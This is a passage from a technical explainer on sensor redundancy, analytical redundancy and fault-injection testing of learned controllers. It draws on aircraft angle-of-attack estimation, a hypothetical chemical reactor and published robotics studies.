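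In *Measuring the Angle of Attack*, Raab and Fezans (2024) studied false alarms by calculating three residuals from real flights of an A320 belonging to DLR, the German aerospace centre. All the sensors were healthy, so a good residual would have stayed small.

The inertial estimate calculates the angle of attack from the aircraft's movement relative to the ground, so wind makes it inaccurate. In an ordinary turn with a wind of about 42 knots, it gave 5.2 degrees when the vane read 3.4. An estimate based on lift worked well in the same turn, but its residual grew to nearly 2 degrees close to a stall because the model assumed that lift increases linearly with angle. An error there could cause a false alarm and confuse a crew who have little margin left.

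The remaining residual compares how fast the vane's reading changes with how fast it should change given the aircraft's motion. It stayed within 0.3 degrees a second during the approach to the stall. In steady flight, though, a frozen vane and a healthy one both give a constant reading, so this residual can reveal the fault only when the aircraft manoeuvres or meets turbulence. Raab and Fezans suggest using the lift-based residual in steady flight and the rate residual in manoeuvres. They had not yet tested either residual with faulty sensors.

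Even a lift-based estimate that was off by 2 degrees could have revealed that the vanes were stuck near Perpignan, because they stayed at about 4 degrees while the aircraft slowed to a stall. Such an estimate would be much less useful for detecting a small calibration error.

Recent research aims to handle faults that affect every sensor. According to EASA's *Enhanced fault detection and diagnosis solutions for air data systems*, Airbus and Delft University of Technology had a €760,000 contract on the subject from November 2022 to November 2024. *An Analytical Redundancy Framework for Detecting Common-Cause Failures* (Porcescu, 2026), from Delft, describes a system that runs separate estimators for the captain's, first officer's and standby sensors and takes the median of the three results. In Airbus's simulator, the system recovered the airspeed and angle of attack even when all the physical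 sensors had faults, but the faults differed between sensors, and identical faults would be a harder test.

*Data Fusion and Data-driven Estimation for Air Data Sensors Fault Diagnosis* (Lima Lopes, 2026) describes learned estimators for Airbus, fitted to about 100 hours of flight tests. Each sensor has one estimator that uses the current flight data and another that uses the recent sequence, and the software combines their results with weights that reflect their uncertainty. The demonstration used a simulated vane that lost sensitivity as it iced up. A hundred hours of flight tests can cover many manoeuvres but few real failures, so simulated faults are hard to avoid.

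Manufacturers have been slow to adopt such methods on airliners. In 2015, Hardier and colleagues wrote that Airbus had used analytical redundancy only on the A380, to detect oscillating faults early. *Signal and model-based fault detection for aircraft systems* reports that a model-based method was also certified on the A350. Both uses concern flight-control faults, and neither lets an airliner fly on an estimated angle of attack.

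### Limits, default actions and simpler control

Some substitutes for a second sensor do not estimate anything.

| Substitute | Protects against | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Range limit | Impossible readings, such as −20 °C in a hot reactor | Plausible wrong readings, such as 75 °C |
| Rate limit | Spikes and sudden jumps | Drift and stuck readings |
| Safe default action | Harm from a fault that the software has detected | Undetected faults, and conditions in which the default is unsafe |
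| Simpler control that does not use the sensor | Loss of the reading while the plant keeps running | Changes that its remaining inputs do not show |
| Handover to an operator | Situations the designers did not foresee | Faults that develop too fast or appear only on a false display |

A rate limit can reject an impossible jump or pass it on slowly. If the reactor's reading suddenly falls from 80 to 50 °C and the software lets it change by only 2 °C a minute, the full error takes 15 minutes to reach the controller. That gives an alarm time to work, but the limit by itself only delays the error. A slow limit also delays the response to a real change, and on the Qantas A330 it kept a false value in use after the sensor had recovered. Limits on authority, covered earlier, have the advantage of working without detecting the fault.

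When the reactor's controller rejects a temperature reading, a default action that commands the coolant valve directly is safer than one that replaces the reading with 80 °C, the reactor's normal temperature. With the replacement value, the controller detects no error and leaves the valve roughly where the bad reading had driven it. A direct command could set a high coolant flow and close the feed, provided the engineers have ruled out a build-up of unreacted material. Boeing's monitors for the 737 MAX also substitute a default value in some cases, which is safe only if every system that receives the value can tolerate it.

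Simpler control lets the plant keep running. The reactor's software could set the coolant flow in proportion to the feed, with some extra flow as a margin. This works without the thermometer, but the software would not respond if the feed's composition changed and the feed released more heat. A learned controller may fall back on a PID loop, but this doesn't help if the loop uses the same faulty thermometer. If that loop has been running in the background, the engineers also have to reset its accumulated-error term, because the false reading will have distorted it.

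An operator who takes over needs to know which readings to trust. Whitlow and Dillard (2020), in *Honeywell Enhancing Airplane State Awareness (EASA) Project*, used a NASA flight simulator to test a system that removes an anomalous reading from the pilot's display after flashing it for 10 seconds. Pilots had asked to be told what is wrong, what it affects, which source is good and what to do. The system also extends recent trends in a straight line to predict when a value will cross its threshold. On the reactor, a residual of 3 K that grew by 0.5 K a minute would cross the 7 K threshold in eight minutes. Such a prediction would give useful warning of a drift but none of a sudden failure.

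The pilots liked the system, but their approval doesn't show how reliably it would detect real faults. Removing a reading is also risky if the software has rejected the wrong one.

### When an estimate can count as a vote

An estimate can serve as a third reading alongside two sensors. If the reactor's two transmitters read 70 and 80 °C and a heat balance gives 78 °C, the median is 78 °C, which is close enough for control. With only one transmitter, the estimate and the reading have the same limits as a pair of real sensors.

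For common-cause failures, an estimate is more useful as a check on the whole group of vanes than as one equal vote. If two vanes freeze at 4 degrees and the estimate is 12, the median is still 4, because the frozen vanes outvote the estimate as they outvoted the working vane at Bilbao. When the estimate is used as a check, a large, lasting residual should raise an alarm and stop the automatic function from acting on the vanes, even though their readings agree.

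Hardier and colleagues list several ways to use an estimate, including treating it like any other sensor and using it only after one or more sensors have failed. They recommend using it to supplement physical sensors, not to replace them. One reason is that an estimate can be less reliable than the sensor it checks. For example, the reactor's heat balance needs one flow and two temperature measurements. At the failure rates that Ottermo and colleagues give, those three instruments together fail roughly 16 times as often as the thermometer alone.

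An estimate may reasonably count as a vote for the controller if it meets these conditions:

1. It does not use the suspect channel or anything calculated from it, and the engineers fitted it against an independent reference.
2. The cause most likely to disable the sensors would not also disable its inputs.
3. Its largest credible error is one the process can tolerate.
4. The software withdraws its vote when an input is invalid or conditions fall outside the range in which the engineers tested it.
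5. It has passed tests with stuck, drifting and sudden faults, and with healthy sensors in unusual conditions.

If any of these is missing, the estimate should only raise an alarm. Giving the estimate a vote in a safety trip requires more, because its instruments and software then become part of the safety function and have to meet that function's safety integrity level (SIL).

The reactor's heat balance could stand in for a second sensor during normal running. Even with its worst combined error of 6.3 K, the reactor would settle at about 86 °C, well below a dangerous temperature. The controller should exclude the heat balance from voting during start-up, when the coolant warms by perhaps half a degree and an error of the same size in one thermometer could double the calculated heat flow or reduce it to zero.

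## Finding single-sensor dependence in a learned controller

A controller trained on data can depend on one sensor even if nobody planned it. Such a controller is often a neural network, a formula with thousands of numbers that training adjusts, so the plant's drawings do not show the dependence. Engineers can detect it by feeding the trained controller false readings in a simulator and observing how the simulated plant responds.

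### Why counting inputs misleads

Suppose a learned controller takes over the reactor's coolant valve and receives forty tags. Fourteen of them come from the reactor thermometer: the current reading, a smoothed copy, ten past readings, the difference from the setpoint and the rate of change. If the thermometer sticks at 75 °C, all fourteen will soon be consistent with a steady 75 °C. Their agreement is no evidence that the reading is correct, because they all depend on the same sensor.

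Designers have good reasons to add such inputs. The current reading alone doesn't show whether the reactor is warming or cooling. Bloor and colleagues describe a polymerisation controller whose designers added past data to its inputs to handle process delays. The simulated polymer reactor in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) has three measurements, one of them a temperature. Adding the error and rate of change for each of two controlled quantities brought the total to seven inputs, at least three of which depend on the thermometer.

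Tracing tags to channels gives the largest number of independent measurements that the controller could be using. The network may use far fewer.

### Testing one channel at a time

The test runs in this order:

1. Trace every tag to the physical channel or channels behind it. The calculated heat removed by the coolant, for example, depends on a flowmeter and two thermometers, so it belongs to three channels.
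2. Put the fault into the channel itself, ahead of any filter or calculation, so that every tag derived from it changes too.
3. Run the controller and a simulated plant together as a closed loop, so that each wrong action changes the plant and the healthy sensors respond to the change.
4. For each channel and type of fault, record the largest change in the controller's action and the worst state the process reaches. Compare both with a run that is identical except for the fault.
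5. Rank the channels by the worst state each can cause.

Editing one tag at a time creates situations that no real fault would produce. If an engineer changes only the current reading to 75 °C, the other thirteen tags still reflect the true temperature. The network may then react only slightly and pass a test that it would fail with a stuck thermometer. Channels that share an input card need an extra test run in which they all fail together.

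Replaying old plant data through the controller is not enough either, because the data cannot change in response to the controller's actions. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) froze the wrist-camera image fed to two robot-arm controllers, π0.5 and GR00T, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. For the first 20 steps, the commands pointed in almost exactly the normal direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99 to 1, where 1 means identical, so a test that checked only the first few commands would have missed the problem. By steps 50 to 79, the similarity was between −0.10 and 0.07, which means the commands bore almost no relation to normal ones.

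Recording both the action and the outcome matters because a controller can make many wrong decisions that do little harm. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, simulated ventilation controlled by carbon dioxide sensors. Each run with faulty sensors was paired with a run that had the same occupants, weather and random disturbances but gave the controller the true carbon dioxide level. At the strongest sensor drift, the controller using raw readings made a different decision from the one in the paired run 7 per cent of the time, but air quality, energy use and comfort barely changed.

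These controllers were simple threshold rules, not learned ones, and the drift was as likely to go up as down. Saad Saoud notes that a constant offset could do more damage. The paired design is still worth copying, because it separates the effect of the fault from ordinary variation.

For the reactor, testing every combination of seven channels, five fault shapes, three fault sizes and four operating conditions takes 420 runs. Computing time should not be an obstacle, because Saad Saoud's whole set of experiments took about 168 seconds, though a detailed reactor model would run more slowly.

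The result can depend heavily on when the fault occurs and how difficult the task is. In one set of Suh and colleagues' tests, π0.5 completed no tasks when the wrist camera froze at the start, but completed 69.3 per cent when it froze after the gripper had closed. The walking robot in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) coped on most terrain with one camera disabled, and struggled only when climbing high obstacles. The reactor tests should therefore include start-up, a hot day and a thermometer that sticks just before the feed increases.

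A simulator fitted to plant records can be accurate in normal operation but wrong about the effects of a controller acting on a false sensor reading, because the records contain few such actions. In *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment*, Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026) fitted a simulator to two years of records from a plant near Copenhagen. In their examples, raising the oxygen setpoint increased the predicted ammonium, although bacteria need oxygen to remove ammonium. They warn that such responses are learned associations that may not reflect cause and effect. For the reactor, a simulator built on heat and material balances and checked against deliberate changes in coolant flow would be safer.

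### Results for the reactor

The next table gives invented results for the learned controller, which moves only the coolant valve and has no cap on its cuts.

| Channel | Tags affected | Fault | Largest cut in coolant flow | Highest true temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor thermometer | 14 | Stuck at 75 °C | 50% | 120 °C, after 20 minutes |
| Reactor thermometer | 14 | Drifts 5 °C low over an hour | 3% | 82 °C |
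| Feed flowmeter | 6 | Stuck at half the true flow | 12% | 85 °C |
| Coolant outlet thermometer | 9 | Reads 5 °C low | 6% | 83 °C |
| Pressure gauge | 3 | Brief false jumps | 40% | 81 °C |

The reactor thermometer ranks first by a wide margin. The pressure gauge would rank second if the ranking used valve movement, but it ranks last because its false jumps are too brief for the reactor to warm much.

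The drift result shows why the test needs large faults as well as small ones. Near 80 °C, this controller cuts the coolant by about 1 per cent for each degree the reading falls. Below 77 °C it cuts the coolant sharply, because in training a reading that low always meant the reactor was too cold. The reading falls below 77 °C when the thermometer sticks, but never during a slow drift, because the reactor warms as the controller cuts the coolant.

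This forty-input controller depends on one sensor to handle overheating. The coolant outlet thermometer shows that the reactor is warming, but the network responds to that reading too weakly to restore the flow.

### What gradients and attribution miss

Engineers can also examine the network without simulating the plant. Gradient sensitivity measures how much the action changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. For a channel, they have to add up the effects through all its tags:

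channel sensitivity = Σ (change in action per unit of tag i) × (change in tag i per unit of the channel)

A channel with many tags can look unimportant if the tags' effects are not added together. For example, fourteen tags that each move the valve by 0.07 per cent per degree together move it by about 1 per cent per degree.

Even the correct sum describes only small changes around the point where the engineers calculate it. At 80 °C, it predicts that a reading of 75 °C will cut the coolant by 5 per cent, which would leave the reactor at about 84 °C. The actual cut is 50 per cent, and the reactor reaches 120 °C. Calculating gradients at other points would help, but a stuck thermometer produces a low reactor reading alongside a hot coolant outlet, and a well-run reactor's records rarely contain that combination.

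A gradient also leaves out the plant's response. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) accounts for it by multiplying a limit on how strongly the controller's action can change with its inputs by a limit on how strongly the building can respond to that action. Unlike a gradient, these limits hold over the whole range of conditions, but they can be so conservative that they give little help in ranking sensors.

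Robot experiments in *Let It Be Simple* (2026) show that a measurement on a controller's neural network can miss a failure in the closed loop. The network turns random numbers into movements, and the researchers measured how strongly small changes in those numbers affect its output. Removing the robot's readings of its own joints left this measure essentially unchanged, but the robot's success rate at completing whole tasks in simulation fell to 18.2 per cent on one set of tasks and 2.0 per cent on another.

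Input attribution estimates how much each input contributed to a particular action. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) estimates a robot controller's dependence on images, language and motor currents from its attention weights, which set how much each input contributes inside the network. *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models* (2026) estimates the images' causal effect on the current action, which is closer to what a fault test measures.

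Both methods show how the controller responds to its current inputs, but not where the plant will be 20 minutes into a fault. Attribution can also divide the credit for one reading among its copies. If each of the fourteen thermometer tags gets 4 per cent and a feed tag gets 10, the feed tag tops the list, although the thermometer accounts for 56 per cent.

An early study used both gradients and failed sensors, and the two methods appear to give conflicting results. In *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017) trained controllers for a simulated racing car with a camera, a laser range finder and physical readings such as speed. They did so with and without sensor dropout, which disconnects whole sensors at random during training. They then divided the gradient for the laser and physical readings by the gradient for the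 camera, so a ratio of 1 means equal sensitivity to the two groups of inputs.

| Training algorithm | Track | Ratio without sensor dropout | Ratio with sensor dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAF | Training | 1.65 | 1.28 |
| NAF | Test | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| DDPG | Training | 1.46 | 1.17 |
| DDPG | Test | 1.47 | 1.17 |

Sensor dropout made the sensitivities more equal. Without it, the laser and physical readings seemed to matter more than the camera, judging by the ratios, yet performance fell sharply when the researchers removed the camera. One likely reason is that an image contains thousands of numbers, so weak responses to each can add up.

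Liu and colleagues also assumed that the system had detected the failure, and they rescaled the remaining inputs to compensate. A camera that kept sending an old image would have been a harder test.

Gradient and attribution scores are good for choosing which channels to test in most detail, but even channels with low scores should get the fault test.

### Experiments with failed inputs

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Rodrigues and Azevedo, 2019) simulates a four-way junction whose controller chooses which traffic gets a green light. The controller's inputs are queue lengths. A failed detector reports a queue of zero, which is wrong but valid because an empty lane gives the same value. The table shows average travel times for controllers trained without dropout, the standard technique of randomly disabling parts of the network during training.

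| Condition | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| All detectors working | 202 seconds |
| One lane's detector at zero for two hours | 223 seconds |
| One whole group of detectors at zero for two hours | 241 seconds |
| Long, random failures of whole groups, about a sixth of the time | 437 seconds |
| Fixed signal timings, which need no detectors | 341 seconds |

One dead lane detector did limited damage because the controller received only the longest queue in each group of lanes, which was often in another lane. Setting the controller's input to zero, instead of the detector's reading, nearly doubled the extra delay, from 21 to 39 seconds. Simulating the fault at the controller's input would therefore have overstated the effect of a single broken detector, whereas editing one of the reactor's fourteen tags would understate the effect of a broken thermometer.

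The controllers in the table were apparently trained with such failures. Controllers trained only with working detectors were very sensitive to small changes in their inputs, and some performed extremely badly.

A controller can also depend on a sensor it does not need. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) trained controllers for five simulated walking and swimming robots, repeating each experiment ten times. They then set one position reading to zero, fixed it at 5, or added noise to it. SAC, a widely used training algorithm, had produced the best controllers on most tasks when the sensors worked, but the performance of those controllers fell rapidly under these faults.

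The researchers then trained SAC again with noise on that reading. The new controllers learned to ignore it and kept working. A much simpler controller that used no sensors and moved the joints in a fixed rhythm also performed reasonably well. The reading was therefore not essential to the task, and the original controllers' sensitivity to it added risk with little benefit.

These older studies used small networks and simple tasks, but much larger robot controllers have the same weakness. The next table shows results from Suh and colleagues for π0.5 on one set of simulated tasks when the wrist camera failed at the start. The robot still had a second camera and readings of its own joints.

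| Wrist camera | Tasks completed | Runs that disturbed other objects | Runs with sustained high force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Frozen | 0% | 42.7% | 36.0% |

A frozen image is like a thermometer stuck at an ordinary temperature, and it was much more dangerous here than a black image. Many robustness tests set an input to zero, which can miss the worst case. However, when the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, both controllers dropped objects more often with a black image than with a frozen one.

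Trials on a real robot gave similar results, though with only ten runs for each condition. π0.5 succeeded in every run with working cameras and in none when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. When the other camera's image was black, it succeeded nine times, but in two of those runs the robot touched something it should not have, which a count of completed tasks alone would not have shown.

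In the wastewater study, by contrast, Simethy and colleagues hid about two hours of recent ammonium readings from their model, and the error in its ammonium predictions rose by only 2.2 per cent. When they hid four measurements for about 12 hours, the errors rose by at most 9.6 per cent. But the model predicts the plant's behaviour and does not operate it, so a poor prediction could not disturb the plant and make later predictions worse. The software also registered the readings as missing, and the model had been trained on records with 43 per cent of the data missing. The result is encouraging for detected failures, but it does not show what a plausible false ammonium reading would do.

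There seem to be few published tests of this kind on learned controllers for chemical plants, so a company cannot rely on the literature to show that its own controller is safe.

### Why training concentrates on a few inputs

Training rewards a controller for performing well with the readings it receives. If the sensors always work during training, it does not penalize the controller for depending on one of them.

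A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a controller combines two thermometers, A and B, giving A a weight w and B a weight 1 − w. If their random errors are independent, with standard deviations σA and σB, the combination is most accurate when

w = σB² / (σA² + σB²)

If thermometer A has an error of 0.1 °C and thermometer B has an error of 0.5 °C, the best weighting while both work gives A a weight of 0.96. But if A sticks 30 °C too low, the combined reading is about 29 °C too low. In a simulator with perfect readings, every weighting works equally well, so the one the controller learns can depend on the random numbers from which training started.

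Learned controllers rely heavily on some inputs because those inputs usually go along with the right action. *ReViP* (2026) describes robots that carry on with a task after a step has failed because they follow the sequence of their own joint positions over what the camera shows. The researchers tested a real robot on picking up and placing a cup. They made the joint readings disagree with the scene, then recorded whether the robot went back for the cup or carried on to the goal. Hiding the joint readings reduced this error but damaged the robot's other abilities. Earlier work summarised in *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models* suggests that controllers underuse the camera because joint readings can be easier to learn from than images.

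The reactor's controller could develop the same problem if engineers trained it to imitate operators. Operators rarely move the coolant valve, so its current position predicts very well where they will leave it. A network could score well by copying the valve-position reading and almost ignoring the temperature, and the flaw would stay hidden until the reactor needed a different valve position.

Retraining a controller without a sensor shows whether the task needs that sensor. *Blind Dexterity* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot whose controller never received readings from its inertial sensor, which measures rotation and tilt, could still balance and recover from pushes, though less robustly. When the researchers also withheld the controller's previous commands, the robot could no longer recover. The reactor's engineers could train a version of their controller without the reactor thermometer.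 If it controlled the temperature almost as well, the other inputs would hold enough information to reduce dependence on the thermometer. If it failed, the plant would need another thermometer or a different safeguard.

### Setting the pass mark

The pass mark should be a limit on the physical state of the plant. A controller could overheat the reactor even while satisfying a rule that no sensor may account for more than 30 per cent of its response, although such a rule would be easy to check.

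With a separate trip at 110 °C, a reasonable requirement would be that no fault in a single channel takes the reactor above 100 °C in any tested condition. The 10-degree gap allows for errors in the simulator. The reactor thermometer fails this test, and the other channels in the table pass by at least 15 degrees.

If a channel fails, the engineers should also check how fast the temperature rises, because a separate trip may still stop the reactor in time. The safety team then has to count the fault among the events that require the trip.

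The people responsible for the plant's safety should set the pass mark, using the same hazard analysis used to set its trips. The controller's developers should supply the model and help with the tests, but they have an interest in passing. Everyone should agree on the pass mark before seeing any results. Saad Saoud fixed thresholds in advance for the building study but made clear that they were choices for the analysis, not safety standards.

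The safety team should also keep some faults secret from the developers. If the developers retrain the controller against the full list until it passes, it may handle the listed faults and little else.

The number of runs limits what a pass can prove. If 300 runs with randomly chosen conditions all stay below the mark, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 such runs would exceed it. With only ten clean runs, the failure rate could be as high as about one in four at the same confidence level. Neither figure applies to faults or conditions that the team left out of the tests.

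A pass applies only to the controller and sensors that the team tested. Retraining the controller or adding a calculated tag can shift the dependence to another channel. Moving a sensor can also matter. In the simulated fluid flows of *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026), controllers trained with one sensor layout typically performed poorly with another, even though no sensor had failed. The team should repeat the test after any of these changes, before the controller moves the valve again.

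## Designing the inputs of a learned controller

The fault tests on the reactor's learned controller showed that one faulty channel, the reactor's only thermometer, could take the reactor to 120 °C. Suppose the plant now adds two more thermometers. The engineers can combine the three readings with a fixed rule and give the network one value, or they can give the network all three readings and let training determine how it uses them. The second option may still leave the controller vulnerable to a fault in a single thermometer, because training on healthy sensors does not reward the network for disregarding a reading that disagrees with the other two.

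### Three thermometers that always agree

A very simple network could estimate the reactor's temperature as a weighted sum of the readings:

estimate = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + w₃y₃

As with two thermometers, any weights that add up to 1 fit the training data equally well if the readings always agree. The table shows what happens if one thermometer later reads 30 °C low and the controller adjusts the coolant until the estimate is 80 °C.

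| Rule | Estimate if A reads 30 °C low | If B does | If C does | Where the reactor settles in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10 °C low | 10 °C low | 10 °C low | 90 °C |
| All the weight on A | 30 °C low | Correct | Correct | 110 °C |
| Weights of 2, −1 and 0 | 60 °C low | 30 °C high | Correct | Passes 120 °C |
| Median | Nearly correct | Nearly correct | Nearly correct | About 80 °C |

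Weights of 2, −1 and 0 fit the training data as well as the others, although they look absurd. Equal weights, which average the inputs, have the smallest worst case of any weighted sum, because at least one of three weights that add up to 1 must be a third or more. Fixed weights therefore can't guarantee a shift of less than 10 °C.

The median of three readings can do better because it can come from a different thermometer each time. One bad thermometer can shift it by no more than the gap between the two good readings. If the good thermometers read 79.5 and 80.5 °C, the shift is at most 1 °C, however wrong the third one is.

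Statisticians describe this difference with the breakdown point. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026), a paper on robot controllers, explains it as how much of the input can be corrupted before the estimate becomes unbounded. One bad reading can make an average of three arbitrarily wrong, while a median of three can tolerate one bad reading but not two.

Noise in real thermometers makes voting slightly less accurate than averaging on fault-free training data. If each thermometer has independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the average of three has an error of about 0.29 °C and the median about 0.33 °C. A network trained to minimise its error on such data will therefore learn to average.

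Plant records are unlikely to contain the faults that would change this. At the failure rate used earlier, two years of records from three thermometers have about a 5 per cent chance of including a failure. *A Redundancy Metric Set within Possibility Theory for Multi-Sensor Systems* describes the same problem in production machines, which may generate plenty of training data but rarely any from failures.

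Engineers could add simulated faults to the training data. A network can compute the median of three readings, which is their sum minus the highest and the lowest. With the noise described above, the median has a smaller mean squared error than the mean once a 30 °C fault appears in about one training sample in 3,500. But the network might learn to reject faulty readings only for the kinds of fault in the simulator, and engineers would have to check it in every operating condition. A fixed median takes a few lines of code and works the same way after every retraining.

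### The case for voting before the network

*Redundancy-orchestrated Information Fusion Exploiting Sensor Redundancy for Improved Model Robustness* (Holst, 2024) explains that sensor defects make a learned model's inputs increasingly unlike its training data, which makes its predictions less accurate. Voting among redundant sensor readings before they reach the network filters out many of these unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can also test the vote separately, and a conventional controller can use the same voted value if the network fails.

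The voting software can also report a validity flag, which shows whether the value is trustworthy, and the spread, which is the difference between the highest and lowest readings. A network that receives both as inputs can't learn what to do with them from fault-free training. If the flag was 1 in every training sample, the network has no data on how to respond to a 0, and the coolant valve could move in either direction the first time the flag changes. A spread of 30 °C would be just as unfamiliar to a network that had only received spreads of 1 or 2 °C.

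Fixed logic outside the network should therefore act on the flag and the spread. The network can receive them too if its training included invalid readings and large disagreements.

The network must not receive the three raw readings alongside their median. If it did, training could put all the weight on thermometer A, which fits fault-free data just as well, and the median would not protect the controller when A fails. Past readings, rates of change and smoothed copies must also come from the median.

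Voting discards information. If one part of the tank runs hot, the thermometer there may be the only one to show it, and a controller that receives only the median can't respond. An alarm on the highest reading would detect the hot spot without letting the network bypass the vote.

### The case for letting the network sort the readings

A vote needs several readings of the same quantity. Robots often have cameras, range finders and joint sensors instead, which measure different quantities, so their readings can't be combined by taking a median. A network can learn how these measurements relate to each other, including relationships that engineers would struggle to write down.

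*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) shows how a learned system might also reject bad sensors. Its controller has a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the sensors' readings. The software rejects sensors whose readings differ too much from the prediction. Training hides some sensors so that the controller learns to work with the rest. In tests that included a driving simulator with up to five failed sensors, this method was consistently the most robust of those compared.

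The simulated failures added various kinds of noise to the sensor data. A thermometer stuck at an ordinary 75 °C is harder to detect than a noisy one. A world model could be used to detect that the coolant was too warm for that reading, but engineers can make the same comparison with a heat balance, using an equation they can inspect.

Good training alone may also help. *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot* (2025) found that fully trained, high-performing agents were more robust to sensor loss than agents early in training. It also found that the value of sensing depends largely on the task, so its results on robots are weak evidence that a controller could safely lose a sensor in a reactor that can overheat in 20 minutes.

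The two approaches work well together. A fixed voting rule can combine readings from sensors that measure the same quantity, and the network can learn how temperature, flow and pressure relate. For the reactor's three thermometers, the case for voting first is much stronger, because they all measure the same temperature and a suitable rule already exists.

### What sensor dropout adds

Disconnecting sensors at random during training (sensor dropout) can prepare a controller for missing readings. Bohez, Verbelen and colleagues (2017), in *Sensor Fusion for Robot Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a version of it on a simulated robot that had to find and pick up a drinks can. The robot used three lidars (laser distance sensors), one on the robot and two in corners of the arena.

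A controller trained with three lidars, one on the robot and two in corners, performed better than one that used only the robot's own. But when the researchers removed the corner lidars, it did worse than a robot moving at random. They then trained it further, dropping each corner lidar half the time while the network learned to reproduce its original outputs. Afterwards, it matched the single-lidar controller when the corner lidars were missing and performed almost as well as before when all three worked.

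The choice of which inputs to drop seems to matter. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* tested a real two-armed robot on six tasks, with five attempts at each. In the tests with vision loss, the software blanked all camera inputs at 10 per cent of the points where the controller planned its next movements.

| Training | Successes with cameras working | Successes with intermittent vision loss |
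|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Dropping the input the controller relied on most | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Dropping inputs at random | 4 of 30 | Not tested |

The targeted method also included a training term that discouraged heavy reliance on any one type of input, so the choice of which inputs to drop may not explain the whole difference. Its robustness also came with worse performance on one task when the cameras were working. The robot failed all five attempts to close a zipper, while the ordinary controller had succeeded three times.

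Dropout can train a network to average redundant sensors, but it does not train it to reject a faulty reading by majority vote. Suppose that training removes one of the reactor's three thermometers at a time and multiplies the other two readings by 1.5, the kind of rescaling that Liu and colleagues used. If the network estimates the temperature as a weighted sum of the readings, the estimate is right in every case only if any two weights add up to two-thirds, so each weight must be one-third. A 30 °C error in one thermometer still shifts the estimate by 10 °C.

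That is better than relying entirely on the failed thermometer. But dropout prepares a controller for missing readings, and a false reading is still part of the input. Dropout is most useful after a vote or another check has found the false reading and removed it.

### Choosing which sensors to back up

The reactor's learned controller uses seven channels, and tripling all of them would require 14 extra instruments. *Optimizing Sensor Redundancy in Sequential Decision-Making Problems* (Nüßlein, Zorn and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for choosing which sensors to back up within a fixed budget. In its model, each sensor has some probability of failing at the start of a run, and a failed sensor reads zero until the run ends. Adding a backup squares the probability of losing the reading, so a 10 per cent chance falls to 1 per cent.

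Twenty sensors can fail in more than a million combinations, so the method simulates only the simpler ones:

1. Run the trained controller with every sensor working, with each sensor missing and with each pair missing.
2. Estimate the controller's average score from these results and the failure probabilities, ignoring runs in which three or more sensors fail.
3. Calculate how much each backup would raise the score, and how much each pair of backups would add to or subtract from their separate gains.
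4. Search for the set of backups with the largest total gain that fits the budget.

The researchers tested this on eight standard control problems and a simulated robot arm, with ten random sets of costs and failure probabilities for each. The table gives the average scores for five of the nine. The last column shows what share of the gain from backing up every sensor was achieved within the budget, which was too small to back them all up.

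| Task | No backups | Chosen backups | All backups | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 424.0 | 493.3 | 498.7 | 93% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 200.1 | 241.5 | 249.5 | 84% |
| Hopping on one leg | 1,979 | 2,674 | 3,221 | 56% |
| Walking on two legs | 160.2 | 215.5 | 273.0 | 49% |
| Grasping a cube with a robot arm | 22.27 | 29.41 | 30.41 | 88% |

For the four smallest problems, the researchers also tried every possible set of backups and confirmed that the method had found the best set. The other five problems were too large for this check. The results support the idea that a few well-chosen backups can provide much of the benefit, though the share varied a lot between tasks.

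A plant would have to change several of the method's assumptions. The method treats a sensor and its backup as independent. If each failed in 10 per cent of runs and 15 per cent of failures affected both, they would both fail in about 2.2 per cent of runs, more than twice the 1 per cent the method assumes. The method also ignores triple failures, which is risky when failures are common. With 20 sensors that each fail in 10 per cent of runs, three or more would fail in about a third of runs.

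The average score is the wrong target for the reactor, because one runaway barely changes the average over thousands of good runs. The engineers could use the highest true temperature instead, and simulate failed channels as stuck readings rather than zeros. Testing seven channels would take only 28 combinations, seven with one failed channel and 21 with two. The engineers should also count a thermometer's backup as two extra thermometers, because taking a median requires three.

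This study seems to have no direct successor, but researchers have worked on related problems. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) covers how to choose which location sensors to switch on when only a limited number can be used. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* adjusted the positions of eight simulated sensors during training. This improved control from two of four starting layouts and made all four less sensitive to shifted sensors.

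Stieger, Stippel and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Sensors are Necessary?*, worked on removing sensors from models of heating and ventilation control. This could save money, but it needs care where safety is involved, because a sensor that adds nothing while everything works may be the only one that can expose a fault.

### The argument that more sensors cause conflict

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that radar and lidar can make a self-driving car less safe, because their readings can conflict with the cameras' and the software then has to choose which to use. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and bases its driving software on cameras.

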